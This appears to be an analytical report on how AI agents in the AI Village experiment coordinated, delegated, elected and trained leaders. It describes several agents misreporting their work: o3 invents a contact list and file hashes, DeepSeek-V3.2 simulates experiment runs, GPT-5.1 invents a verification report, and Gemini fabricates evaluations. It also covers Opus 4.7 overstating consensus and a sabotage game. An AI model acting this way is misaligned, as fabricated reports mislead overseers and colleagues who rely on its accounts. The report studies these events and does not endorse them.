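DeepSeek itself later organised others from an unusually weak position. In the last week of May 2026, staff let the agents in #rest choose their own goals. DeepSeek built a framework for tracking whether the Village's projects would be preserved, tried a training method on three of them and started coordinating a rollout across the Village. It had no working command line at the time and cannot use graphical programs, so it had to get other agents to carry out all the steps. Together, these requests made up a joint project that followed DeepSeek's plan, which went beyond asking for help. They probably also explain part of its high delegation rate.

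The evidence for the rollout is thin. AI Digest's account comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was working in #rest that week, and the account is inconsistent about when the command line stopped working. DeepSeek also has a record of overstating its work. It later announced that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found none. A project that runs on other agents' computers is somewhat harder to make up, because it produces results only if those agents do something. DeepSeek had no form or password that the other agents needed, so its rollout could continue only as long as they were willing to help.

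Gemini 3.1 Pro kept many records but had little control. It called itself the "Cartographer" and maintained a registry with DeepSeek that listed 34 Village projects by 29 May 2026. The 34th was a supposed anomaly in the Village's history, in which events seemed to leak from one day into another. Several agents had theories about this before Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out on the Monday that the missing days were a weekend. Gemini also recorded milestones for Claude Opus 4.5, which was mass-producing tiny philosophical texts and had passed 845,000 of them. AI Digest describes Gemini logging these counts for days with many timestamps.

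The registry listed what agents had already done, and there is no sign that anyone used it to choose their next task. Claude Opus 4.5 would have kept writing at the same pace without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore fails the test for a coordinator, although it had the title and kept the records. It received 332 requests from other agents and made only 119. Agents made some of these requests because Gemini could post on GitHub, which it did for them until staff told it to stop. Other agents asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a similar service, and it refused at least four times, according to its own memory note on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

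Some later record-keepers had a mandate. Staff gave Claude Opus 4.8 the goal of helping every other agent reach its own goal, and AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes it keeping the Village Hub up to date and checking whether others' work was live. In the November 2026 census of AI agents, the group restricted who could change the main record. A memory note on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* names five agents that could merge entries, and all other agents had to submit theirs through one of the five. o3 had held a similar position during the poverty project, but only because nobody else could log in.

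### Proposing the plan

In late May 2026, staff asked the agents in #best to train their own leader. They were to do this by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, through a service called Tinker. Four agents took part in the opening discussion: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Staff reconstructed the exchange in the newsletter, and AI Village gives the moves in this order:

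1. GPT-5.5 described the leader's personality. It wanted a manager that would hand out tasks for the team, without much vision of its own.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this and suggested starting from a very small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Tinker did not offer the second.
3. While the others were still getting their bearings, Opus 4.7 drafted ten scenarios, each with the reply that a good leader would give. In one of them an agent had been silent for four hours. Another was about how to avoid forcing a consensus.
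4. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught up and proposed a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for better performance. GPT-5.5 had stayed silent since its opening message.
5. Opus 4.7 assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed, passed over Gemini's suggestion and told Kimi K2.6 that the group was close to a consensus, provided Kimi was happy with it.
6. Kimi was happy with it, and the training began.

When Opus 4.7 told Kimi that consensus was near, only Opus 4.7 had backed the small model. Gemini had proposed a different one, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi had not given a view. Kimi then agreed, which made two supporters out of four agents. AI Village describes Opus 4.7 as pretending that the group had nearly agreed, and notes that it was acting out its own scenario about forced consensus. More charitably, it may have taken silence for consent. That would explain why it counted GPT-5.5, but not why it left out Gemini's objection,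 which was in the chat.

According to AI Digest's summary of the same week, Opus 4.7 first read Tinker's documentation, then asked the group what the leader should be good at, what personality it should have and what data to train it on. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 described the personality before these questions or in answer to them. None of the questions covered how capable the underlying model needed to be, which was the point on which Gemini disagreed and staff later intervened. An agent that frames a discussion can influence the outcome by leaving a topic out.

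Being early also helped. Accepting a finished draft takes one short message, while an agent that wants a different plan has to spend turns reading the material and writing its own version as the first one gains support. Opus 4.7's ten scenarios went straight into the training set of 35 examples. The other 25 came from the Village's history, and other agents had some influence over those. Kimi picked the days it thought showed good leadership, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 searched them for examples.

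For those first days, Claude Opus 4.7 meets both conditions for a self-appointed coordinator. Nobody had given it the role, and the others used the model it chose and some of its data. It is hard to tell how much its proposals contributed to this, because Opus 4.7 also completed more successful training runs than any other agent, and the others may have followed its plan partly because it was doing most of the work. AI Digest's chart for #best gives it a net delegation rate of +0.4, second only to Fine-Tuned Leader, while the chart for #rest gives it 0.0. Its tendency to direct others therefore probably depended on what it was doing in #best.

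No agent overturned the choice of a small model. The group kept training new versions of it until the third day, when staff told them to use the most capable model they could and suggested a second copy of Kimi K2.6. The new plan gave Kimi a larger role, because the agents now collected their examples by prompting it to behave like the leader they wanted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took charge more openly during the poverty project in October 2025. The agents had prepared a campaign on Reddit, but three of them found that the site blocked their connection. Gemini declared that the group was in a "Sunk Cost Trap" and ordered everyone to switch at once to emailing charities. The agents already knew the idea from the week when they had coached one another, which probably made the order easier to accept. According to AI Digest, the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of the day.

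Gemini had decided what the group would do, and the others worked out how to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the emails to the most important organisations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for the next group, and Claude Opus 4.1 looked for further candidates. Gemini took no part in this because it spent the day trying to get back into its email account. It influenced the group only by proposing a direction when the old one had failed. A day earlier, the agents had adopted a plan of GPT-5's in similar circumstances. After they concluded that Google Docs would not display their documents to the public, GPT-5 proposed hosting plain text files on the project's website instead.

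A proposal is easier to act on when it is specific. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in a setup built on Claude Code, arrived in January 2026 while the other agents were discussing frameworks for a quiz. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* quotes it proposing a simple web page as the first task, with the folder to put it in and the question file to load. Another agent could have started immediately. But proposing a good first task makes an agent a coordinator only if another agent takes it up or plans around it.

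Proposing a plan also gives an agent little influence if the others already have the same one. At the start of the benchmark goal in July 2025, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately wrote nearly identical frameworks, all named AIVOP. If any one of them had written nothing, the group would still have had much the same document. Models trained on similar material may often converge like this, which can make a group look well organised even without a coordinator.

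When agents have separate goals, there may be no common plan to propose. In the week when Claude Opus 4.7 was steering the talks in #best, the agents in #rest could do as they liked, and within minutes most of them had started on essays, poems and games. Claude Haiku 4.5 first proposed a "Village Intelligence Architecture", an analysis of all the other agents. It then looked at what they were making, said that its project was about them rather than something of its own, and withdrew the proposal.

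## How other agents responded: agreeing, carrying out and believing

An agent that gets a request can agree to it, carry it out, and believe the claims behind it, but agents often do only some of these. In the second half of 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village, and it awarded itself points for the quality of those relationships. AI Digest's *DeepSeek-V3.2* recounts that GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and another agent repeatedly warned it against scoring relationships. DeepSeek apologised, described its method in new words and kept scoring, so it agreed without complying. In March 2026, the group voted GPT-5 out of a game for sabotage it had not committed, and GPT-5 complied without good reason to believe its accusers. Beliefs can also spread among agents when nobody has requested anything.

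### Agreement and follow-through

According to AI Digest, other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests, but the follow-through rate was only 71%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 119 requests, the rates were 96% and 89%. Both agents agreed about as often when others made requests of them. o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received and carried out 82%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to 97% of 332 and carried out 90%. The table adds four more agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and starts with the lowest follow-through rate.

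| Agent | Requests made | Others agreed | Others carried out | Requests received | It agreed | It carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 192 | 96% | 71% | 51 | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 100% | 79% | 116 | 99% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 94% | 83% | 93 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95 | 99% | 88% | 74 | 87% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 | 96% | 89% | 332 | 97% | 90% |
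| GPT-5.1 | 191 | 96% | 92% | 224 | 96% | 86% |

An agent did not have to be a coordinator for others to agree to its requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a registry that nobody seems to have worked from, yet others agreed to its requests as often as to o3's. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the group accepted an agent as its organiser. It may only mean that agents mostly ask for reasonable things.

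Follow-through varies more. Other agents left about 56 of o3's requests undone, compared with about 13 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, since o3 left more than three months before Gemini arrived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in the Village throughout o3's stay, carried out 81% of the requests it received, according to AI Digest's figures. If one request in five commonly failed at that time, o3's failed about ten percentage points more often than usual. The requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made are a less useful comparison because there were only 24. Others carried out 19, and two more failures would have lowered its rate to o3's.

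The two rates also seem to use different totals. Claude Opus 4.7 received 74 requests, and AI Digest puts its agreement rate at 87%, but 64 out of 74 rounds to 86% and 65 out of 74 rounds to 88%. AI Digest must have left some requests out of the agreement rate, most likely those that got no clear answer. The follow-through rates fit the full totals. The gap between o3's 96% and 71% may therefore include requests that other agents ignored, as well as ones they accepted and never finished.

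Many of the failures in 2025 probably happened because agents could not do what they had agreed to do. They often learned only after saying yes that they could not open a file or log in to a site. Agents followed through more often in 2026, which fits this explanation because newer models were better at using their computers. Forgetting would produce much the same figures, since an agent can lose track of any request it does not write down.

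Polite assent is harder to detect when the agent also reports having done the work. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran experiments on different models for Kimi K2.6, but AI Digest reports that it later admitted simulating some of the runs because it had no access to the models. Anyone reading only the chat would have seen it agree to the request and report results. GPT-5.1 once wrote a verification report on a code change that did not exist, then confessed. AI Digest's agent pages do not explain how it decides whether an agent followed through. If it relies on the chat, the true follow-through rates are lower than the published ones.

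AI Digest's dataset could settle some of this. A researcher could take each request that an agent accepted, check whether it appeared in the agent's next memory note, and then look through the screenshots for an attempt to carry it out. Binksmith suggests that outside researchers study a related question, how the agents' cooperativeness varies over time.

A further explanation applies particularly to o3. Some of the things it asked for did not exist.

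### The 93-person contact list

In May and June 2025, the agents had to write a story and gather 100 people to celebrate it. o3's main task was to find a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, it made up a budget and a phone and emailed one venue in 26 days. Staff eventually told the agents to drop the search and pick a park. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already promoting the event when o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which it had also made up.

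o3 was probably not lying. Tekofsky reports that it habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later forgot that the data was fake. Staff reviewed about 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. For the other agents, a sincere false claim is harder to spot than a lie, because the one making it behaves as if it were true.

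The list spread when o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. It is unclear whether this counts as carrying out the request. But the list now had a document with the right name and number, and an agent that found it could easily have concluded that the contents had gone missing.

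All four agents in the Village at the time then spent four days searching for the contacts. According to AI Digest, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so quoting one implies having the file. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village's helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in the search, but staff do not mention it making a list. By 13 June, the agents also believed that people had filled in their sign-up form and that the responses had been lost.

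Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, and staff noticed at the time that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into memory. Claims about files were easier to believe because the agents so often failed to open each other's files that a missing one gave them little reason to doubt that it existed. After consolidation, each agent's own notes also supported the story. The matching notes of four agents could look like independent confirmation, but all four had got the claim from o3.

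Several simple checks could have stopped the search. An agent could have asked o3 for a name from the list, or for a message showing that anyone had compiled it. The history search tool would have helped find such a message, although it is unclear whether the agents had the tool in 2025. The agents could also have opened the sign-up form. Claude Opus 4 opened it two days before the event and found eight real sign-ups when the agents thought they had none. The agents kept searching even though viewers repeatedly told them that the file had never existed.

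Accounts differ on the dates. The recap places the list after the choice of a park, which AI Digest's timeline dates to 10 June, but the timeline also has the agents discussing the list on 3 June. If the recap has the order right, the four days ran from 10 to 13 June. On the 13th, a staff member told the agents categorically that no responses had been lost, and said that one agent had probably hallucinated the idea before they all recorded it. The agents gave up and accepted that the list had never existed. The message may have convinced them, but neither account gives this as the reason.

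Tekofsky estimates that the list took up more than eight hours of every agent's time, which matches four days of two hours each. That is about a sixth of the 48 hours the Village ran during this goal. In the same weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed all the other agents one of its pictures for the story, and they ignored it. AI Digest says it does not know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some does not. One possible reason is that o3's claim came with a job for somebody to do.

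Newer models can pass on an interpretation in much the same way. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer, floomf2653, reconstructed a case from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and the loan was coming due when someone broke into its account and transferred out most of its balance. Several users then urged it to repay the lender. GLM-5.2, whose goal concerned the agents' well-being, told the chat that this was a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory about ignoring spam to one about ignoring pressure over the loan. The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 found a message in which it had passed on one of the repayment requests. The message fitted so badly with the idea of a pressure campaign that Opus 4.5 concluded someone had impersonated it.

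floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's description led Opus 4.6 to decide against repaying. The timing fits, but Opus 4.6 had refused to send its whole balance an hour before GLM-5.2 first described a campaign, and the break-in gave it a reason of its own to be suspicious. The effect on Opus 4.5 is clearer, since it came to doubt its own messages. GLM-5.2 had hardly organised anyone's work, and its net delegation rate on the chart for #rest is 0.0.

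### Accusations and votes in the sabotage game

From 5 to 13 March 2026, the agents built a role-playing game together while some of them secretly tried to spoil it. No agent outranked another, and they could all inspect the code. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* gives the rules that staff set:

1. Each morning, every agent privately rolled a die. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game.
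2. Any agent could call a meeting, which began once three others agreed to it. The group could hold up to four a day.
3. The agents had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote. An agent that lost the vote moved to another chat room and stopped working on the game until the next day.
4. The agents revealed their roles only in a discussion at the end of the day.

With twelve agents, the die would produce an average of two saboteurs a day. Some suspicion was therefore sensible, but before any evidence came in, each agent had a five-in-six chance of being innocent.

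#### The vote against GPT-5

GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary of it. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that on the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and went looking for proof. It examined one of GPT-5's scripts, which had badly uneven indentation. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the different widths of blank space into the letters E and G, got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and treated this as a possible hidden egg.

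DeepSeek's test was likely to find "EGG" by chance, because a random sequence of fourteen Es and Gs contains it about 90% of the time. The script contained no other reference to eggs, which any agent could have confirmed by opening it. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek anyway, and GPT-5, which had not been a saboteur on any day of the game, was apologetic.

The five-minute limit helps explain the result. Agreeing took one message, while testing DeepSeek's reading would have required opening the file and working through the spacing. A wrong vote also lost the group only one agent's work for the rest of the day. Still, the agents could have let the meeting end in a tie, and under the rules nobody would have left.

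The agents were equally united when they were right. On 10 March, Claude Opus 4.5 added food items with names such as "farmFreshOmelet", and a scanner belonging to the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 flagged the word "omelet". Within minutes, the agents voted unanimously to remove Claude Opus 4.5, which was a saboteur. The agents could not tell from a unanimous vote whether a case rested on a forbidden word in the code or on a pattern one of them had imagined.

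#### Claude Sonnet 4.5's confession

On another day of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update in the public chat that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out at once, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet wrongly replied that the others were confusing the chat with its private memory, which is separate.

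The accusers backed down. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich reports that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

The agents had some reason for doubt. Those that could not find the confession among their recent messages had to choose between Sonnet's word and a log from Opus 4.6, in a game where either could have been lying. Opus 4.5 did not have that excuse, because it had read the confession itself. It backed down because of a confident denial, even though a second agent's logs supported it.

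*The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a similar episode involving the same two agents in November 2025. Zack M. Davis, a subscriber to Opus 4.5's blog, left a comment there asking whether Opus 4.5 was too gullible, and it replied. Sonnet 4.5 mistook the comment for one on its own blog, failed to find it there, and announced in capitals that this was the fourth false completion of the day. Opus 4.5 correctly noted that the comment would have been on Opus's blog, not Sonnet's. But when it checked, it misread a page on the blogging site that did not display existing comments, and concluded that it had hallucinated its reply. It told the other agents and wrote a blog post about the supposed mistake. A reader later pointed out that the reply existed.

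Davis sees this as the better model deferring to a worse one. Opus 4.5 did look for evidence rather than defer blindly, but Sonnet's announcement affected how it interpreted an ambiguous page. Since the Village has few copies of any model, these two episodes may reflect Opus 4.5's tendencies more than those of agents in general.

#### Corrections that worked

Agents corrected some false alarms themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro announced "confirmed sabotage" in one set of code changes and closed it. The next morning it found that it had misread the comparison between the old and new code, took responsibility and promised to restore the work. After GPT-5.1 admitted inventing the verification report, it made it a rule to download the current code before making any claim about it.

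The agents also required two reviewers for every change and kept a scanner running to check for more than 45 forbidden words. Only two eggs got past these checks. One was a picture that Claude Opus 4.6 drew on the last day using only numbers, so that no forbidden word appeared. The group repeatedly declared a perfect defence while the egg was already in the game. A second reviewer added little protection if both reviewers relied on the same scanner.

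### Confidence, consensus and rank

Kozobarich writes that in the Village "consensus has gravity", meaning that when several agents agree on an interpretation, their agreement starts to feel like evidence. She compares this with an experiment on the Mandela effect, where many people share the same false memory. Researchers had agents join a group discussion in which others offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents later repeated the falsehoods as memories.

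Agents may defer to confidence and consensus more than to rank. The contact list and the vote against GPT-5 support the first part of this claim, that agents defer to confidence and consensus. o3 and DeepSeek each began alone, and consensus formed only after others had accepted a confident statement. In the dispute over Sonnet 4.5's confession, a single confident agent prevailed against two accusers who had logs. Confidence therefore seems to come first, and the consensus that follows makes the belief harder to correct.

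The comparison with rank is much weaker. The agents sometimes followed a peer's example or their own judgment over what staff had said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rolled a 1, which made it a saboteur, but refused to sabotage the game as staff had instructed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. The group also let a vote stand after staff had explained that the agent concerned had suffered a technical fault. But both Sonnet models complied the next time they became saboteurs, and in June 2025, o3 chose a park immediately after staff told the agents to stop looking for venues. Agents also carried out 99% of the requests made by Fine-Tuned Leader, which held a formal post, compared with 71% for o3. This suggests that rank matters a good deal, although staff had made following the leader the goal, and the agents in #best were more capable than those of 2025.

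Agents also resist each other. In 2026, GPT-5.1 corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro about replying to humans, and according to AI Digest, Gemini insisted that its prompt allowed it to reply. If the dispute concerned people who had written first, Gemini was right, since staff require approval only for unsolicited contact. Gemini was relying on a staff rule to disagree with a colleague who spoke with some authority on ethics, which is closer to deferring to rank than to confidence. GPT-5.1 was often the last to hold out. AI Digest describes it repeatedly asking whether a published number measured a piece of work or the agent that made it.

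Who passes on a request can also matter. When Claude Opus 4.5 relayed the demand that Claude Opus 4.6 send away its play money, Opus 4.6 replied that it would not do so based on a relayed message and that the person should email it directly. In the table above, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.5 each turned down more than a tenth of the requests they clearly answered. DeepSeek-V3.2 resisted less usefully, continuing to score its relationships despite warnings from several colleagues.

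By late 2026, agents were also checking each other's claims more systematically. After a months-long effort to gain Twitter followers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported its growth from a starting figure of 236. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the report and found that the true starting figure was 190. Sonnet accepted the correction, which made its result look better. GPT-5.5 caught Gemini 3.1 Pro using a script to make up evaluations of 160 items, and Gemini admitted it. In both cases, an agent could compare a specific claim with a record or a method. The agents searching for o3's contacts had no file to check, and they could not tell from its absence whether it had ever existed.

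## Elected and trained leaders as a comparison

Agents carried out almost everything that Fine-Tuned Leader asked of them, but formal leaders had not always had so much influence. In the year before its week in charge, the agents had tried taking turns to lead and had held an election. They soon stopped taking turns, and the election winner chose the goal but had little control over the work.

### Taking turns in June 2025

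The agents first set up formal leadership just after their story event in a San Francisco park. AI Digest reports that on 19 June 2025 the four agents reviewed 13 responses to a feedback survey. Nine favoured rotating the leadership, and the others were split among individual agents. o3 then drew up a calendar in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 for a week each.

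If each agent answered no more than once, at least nine of the 13 responses came from humans, perhaps people who had attended or followed the event. So the mandate for rotation may have come mostly from people who would not have to work under it. AI Digest records only one rule, the order of the turns, and mentions no power to assign tasks and no way to remove a leader.

o3 may have seen the rotation as giving up a role it already held. AI Digest follows its description of the calendar with a poem, probably o3's, whose speaker "crowned the memo as my throne" and now hands the ribbon on. That would fit o3's request rate, which was at its highest that spring. But o3 still kept the calendar that told the others when to take over.

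Claude 3.7 Sonnet's turn began on a Tuesday, and there is little sign that it directed anyone. That day Gemini 2.5 Pro, locked out of its Google account, tweeted its password in an appeal for support. Claude Opus 4 emailed the Village's helpdesk, and Sonnet posted on Gemini's behalf. On Wednesday each agent proposed three small web tools, and the group voted to build a time zone scheduler. After a viewer pointed out that plenty of these already existed, the group switched to researching what users wanted. Sonnet started drafting the survey, but the group's vote and the viewer's comment had settled what to work on.

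On Thursday 26 June, staff began the merchandise contest, in which each agent competed alone. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the agents kept sharing technical fixes but no longer had a joint plan for a leader to decide on. The contest ran until 15 July, covering the rest of Sonnet's turn and all of Opus's and Gemini's.

o3's week would have begun on 14 July and included a two-day holiday, when the agents could again do as they liked. AI Digest does not mention the rotation in its account of that break. o3 did run a role-playing game for the others, about AI agents breaking into a large company, but it volunteered because a viewer had suggested playing one. The next joint goal, which AI Digest dates to 18 July, began with three agents separately writing nearly the same framework. As far as the record shows, the rotation was in force for two working days.

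### The January 2026 election

On Monday 5 January 2026, staff asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes several Claude and Gemini agents immediately proposing voting procedures and platforms for candidates. GPT-5 planned to collect the votes with a Google Form and set a detailed timetable with a deadline of 10:35, about half an hour into the working day.

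GPT-5 never published the form. The agents waited for it until 11:25, then voted in the chat instead. They used approval voting, in which each voter backs as many candidates as it likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine approvals each.

With only about eleven agents in the Village, most voters must have approved of all or nearly all of the three candidates. Approval was therefore a weak test of who would lead well. Later that week, Gemini 2.5 Pro was posting "I am waiting" messages about every 45 seconds and could not stop.

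The agents held a quick runoff, which DeepSeek won with seven votes. The other two candidates got one and none. Eight agents voted, down from at least nine in the first round. The margin may overstate DeepSeek's initial support, because agents vote publicly in the chat and later voters can side with whoever is ahead.

The missing form may also have helped DeepSeek, which works only through typed commands and would have had trouble filling in a Google Form. If it approved of itself in the chat, the switch to chat voting gave it the ninth approval that put it in the runoff.

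DeepSeek chose a text-based interactive game as the week's goal. On Tuesday, the agents' software still showed a banner with the instruction to elect a leader, and the agents were unsure whether to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week, not a day. This was the natural reading, since staff had asked for a leader to choose "this week's goal". The agents then went back to work on the game.

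On Friday, after finishing the game, the agents held another election, although DeepSeek's term as leader still had a day left under GPT-5.1's ruling. DeepSeek won 9–0, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently the other candidate, voted for it. The group may have wanted to give DeepSeek permission to set a second goal, since DeepSeek then chose one, a knowledge base about the Village's recent history.

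#### The winner and the clerks

Twice in a week, DeepSeek chose a project and everyone else worked on it. The agents would probably have built something else without its choice, so it had more influence over a whole group than most self-appointed coordinators did. But staff had only given the leader the power to choose the goal. They had not said that it could assign tasks, settle disputes or decide how long it would serve.

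Other agents filled those gaps without a mandate. GPT-5 acted as a self-appointed coordinator of the election, and its timetable kept the others waiting 50 minutes past the deadline for a document they never saw. GPT-5.1 had no more right than any other agent to say how long the term lasted, but its answer stood for three days. AI Digest calls GPT-5.1 a "governance clerk" in its profile of the model.

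The clerks probably did not change who led. Seven of eight voters preferred DeepSeek when they had to pick one candidate, so a simple vote at 10:35 might well have produced the same winner. If GPT-5.1 had ruled for daily elections, the 9–0 result suggests that DeepSeek would have kept winning them. The clerks did control how much time the group spent choosing a leader. GPT-5's procedure took up much of a morning, and GPT-5.1's ruling meant the agents did not have to repeat it on Tuesday.

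Once work on the game began, other agents did much of the organising too. Claude Opus 4.5 took each corrected version through testing, and any agent that found a fault could hold up the release. DeepSeek gave the final sign-off, but only after every tester had passed the game. A self-appointed coordinator seems to have managed much of the work towards the goal the elected leader had set.

DeepSeek's post as leader also did not make up for its limited tools. On Friday it had the finished knowledge base on its own computer, which the others could not reach. It could not use Google Drive's website, and when it tried to paste the file into the chat in twelve encoded pieces, the length limit cut off the first. The others were still waiting for the file at the end of the day. They had waited for o3 in much the same way during the poverty project, when o3 held no post.

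DeepSeek's later net delegation rate of +1.0 probably covers only the months after staff split the chat, so it cannot show whether being elected made DeepSeek more inclined to direct others.

### Training a leader

Staff created a much stronger formal post in late May 2026, when they asked the agents in #best to train their own leader. GPT-5.5 wrote the job description for a manager that would hand out tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 steered the group towards a very small model. According to AI Village, the agents eventually aimed for a leader that was "concise, calm, evidence-seeking, and consensus-building" and would make decisions the group could reverse.

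Staff were surprised by how little the agents wanted from a leader. When staff asked separate copies of the same models outside the Village, the copies gave more ambitious answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended empowering people rather than micromanaging them, GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement, and Claude Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness among a leader's qualities.

AI Village suggests that dozens of hours in the Village may have shifted the agents' preferences, or that models trained as assistants tend to do the smallest version of a task that a human might have meant. It concedes that a single run cannot settle this. The questions also differed. The outside copies described a good leader in general, while the agents in the Village had to specify one they could train within days, and a rule for assigning tasks is much easier to turn into training examples than self-awareness.

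#### The small models

The agents started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and trained one version after another. According to AI Digest, the first version gave empty replies because the training had taught it to be too brief. The second gave replies of a sensible length, but they contained markup from its private reasoning. The third looked good enough to try in the Village.

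AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* reports that when staff switched the leader on, two agents welcomed it and GPT-5.5 sent it a practice scenario. The leader said nothing for eight minutes, and staff shut it down. It had spent the time reasoning about which part of the screen to click and never found the tool for sending a chat message.

Claude Opus 4.7 blamed the form of the training data, which had taught the model what a leader writes but not how to send it. The examples showed a leader replying to short descriptions of a team's situation, while the Village's prompts are long and require a tool call in reply.

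Ten more versions followed. The agents unanimously but reluctantly chose the tenth, which had the best scores but a known fault in its output. GPT-5.5 insisted that they describe the fault when they submitted the model to staff. On 28 May the model managed one coherent reply, then began posting the text of tool calls as chat messages instead of making the calls. Within three minutes it had sent staff the same complaint about this eight times. According to Opus 4.7, the model had learned the format of tool calls but not how to make them work.

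The agents considered going back to version eight, until they found that its training data contained 34 examples of the same format. Staff then told them to switch to Kimi K2.6.

#### The missing line

Switching to Kimi K2.6 solved the tool problem because the model already worked as an agent in the Village. Training a second copy on Kimi's own replies was a form of self-distillation, which teaches a model to do by default what it would otherwise do only with detailed instructions.

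The new versions still had a puzzling fault. When one had to name the group's goal, it wrote a placeholder instead. The agents assumed that placeholders had got into the training data. Claude Opus 4.8, which joined that day, built a test from scenarios held back from training and traced the fault to the test prompt, which didn't state the goal. When Opus 4.8 added one line naming the current goal and reran the test on the same trained model, the score rose from 0.793 to 0.927 with no serious failures.

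The leader's prompt had lacked a fact that every ordinary agent's prompt includes. The agents had spent days revising their models' training, but the largest single gain AI Digest reports came from adding a line with this fact to the leader's prompt. Three runs of the next version also scored above 0.90, about the same as the earlier version with the added line.

When staff installed the corrected model on 28 May, its prompt contained the wrong goal, "Pick your own goal!", which belonged to #rest. The leader told the others what its prompt contained and that staff were looking into the mismatch. The agents voted unanimously to keep the leader, partly because it had reported the problem without inventing an answer.

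#### Disagreement over the training data

Accounts of the Kimi leader differ on how much training data it had. AI Village counts 22 unique rows, each containing one example. AI Digest gives two version names, "v4-curated56" and "v7-aug-64", which suggest 56 and 64 examples. Neither account explains the names, but both could be right if the agents made several variants of each original example. The "aug" may well stand for "augmented", a common term for enlarging a dataset this way.

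The training sets for the Qwen versions were also small, with at most 89 rows by AI Village's count. Staff say a model usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to start learning a simple behaviour, but they think 22 might be enough to teach a style of giving orders to a model that can already do everything else. They also ask whether training did more than putting the same 22 examples in the prompt would have. Training did make the leader cheaper to run, because its prompt did not have to include the examples each time.

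#### A first day in charge

On 29 May, the next version of the leader began by opening the Village's public website, which was showing the leader's own screen live. Each screenshot then contained an earlier picture of the same screen, and the leader could not make progress on anything else. It wrote to the other agents about "[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader" as if this were a different agent, and recommended that staff restart it. Gemini 3.5 Flash told the leader twice that it was describing itself, and the leader acknowledged the messages but carried on.

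After closing the page, the leader proposed that the group build a toolkit for coordinating agents and assigned each part to a named agent. The team finished the toolkit about an hour later. The permanent leader took over the following Monday, and its first project was Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village. AI Village describes Village Pulse as the leader's first project, although the toolkit came earlier.

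### Fine-Tuned Leader's week

The goal for the week of 1 June 2026 was "Follow your leader!". Fine-Tuned Leader had four followers: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. It announced Village Pulse four minutes into the working day and gave each of them a part to write. Claude Opus 4.7, which had done the most to train the leader, was now in #rest.

AI Digest describes the leader working in timed rounds, typically three to six a day. In each round it assigned tasks, explained how it would judge the results, and told everyone when to report back. It also wrote code and ran tests itself.

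Fine-Tuned Leader delegated at a far higher rate than any self-appointed coordinator. It made 111 requests and received 12 in 27 active hours, for a net delegation rate of +3.7, compared with +0.3 for o3. The gap is even wider per message. Fine-Tuned Leader made about three requests for every two of its 70 messages, while o3 made one for every 38.

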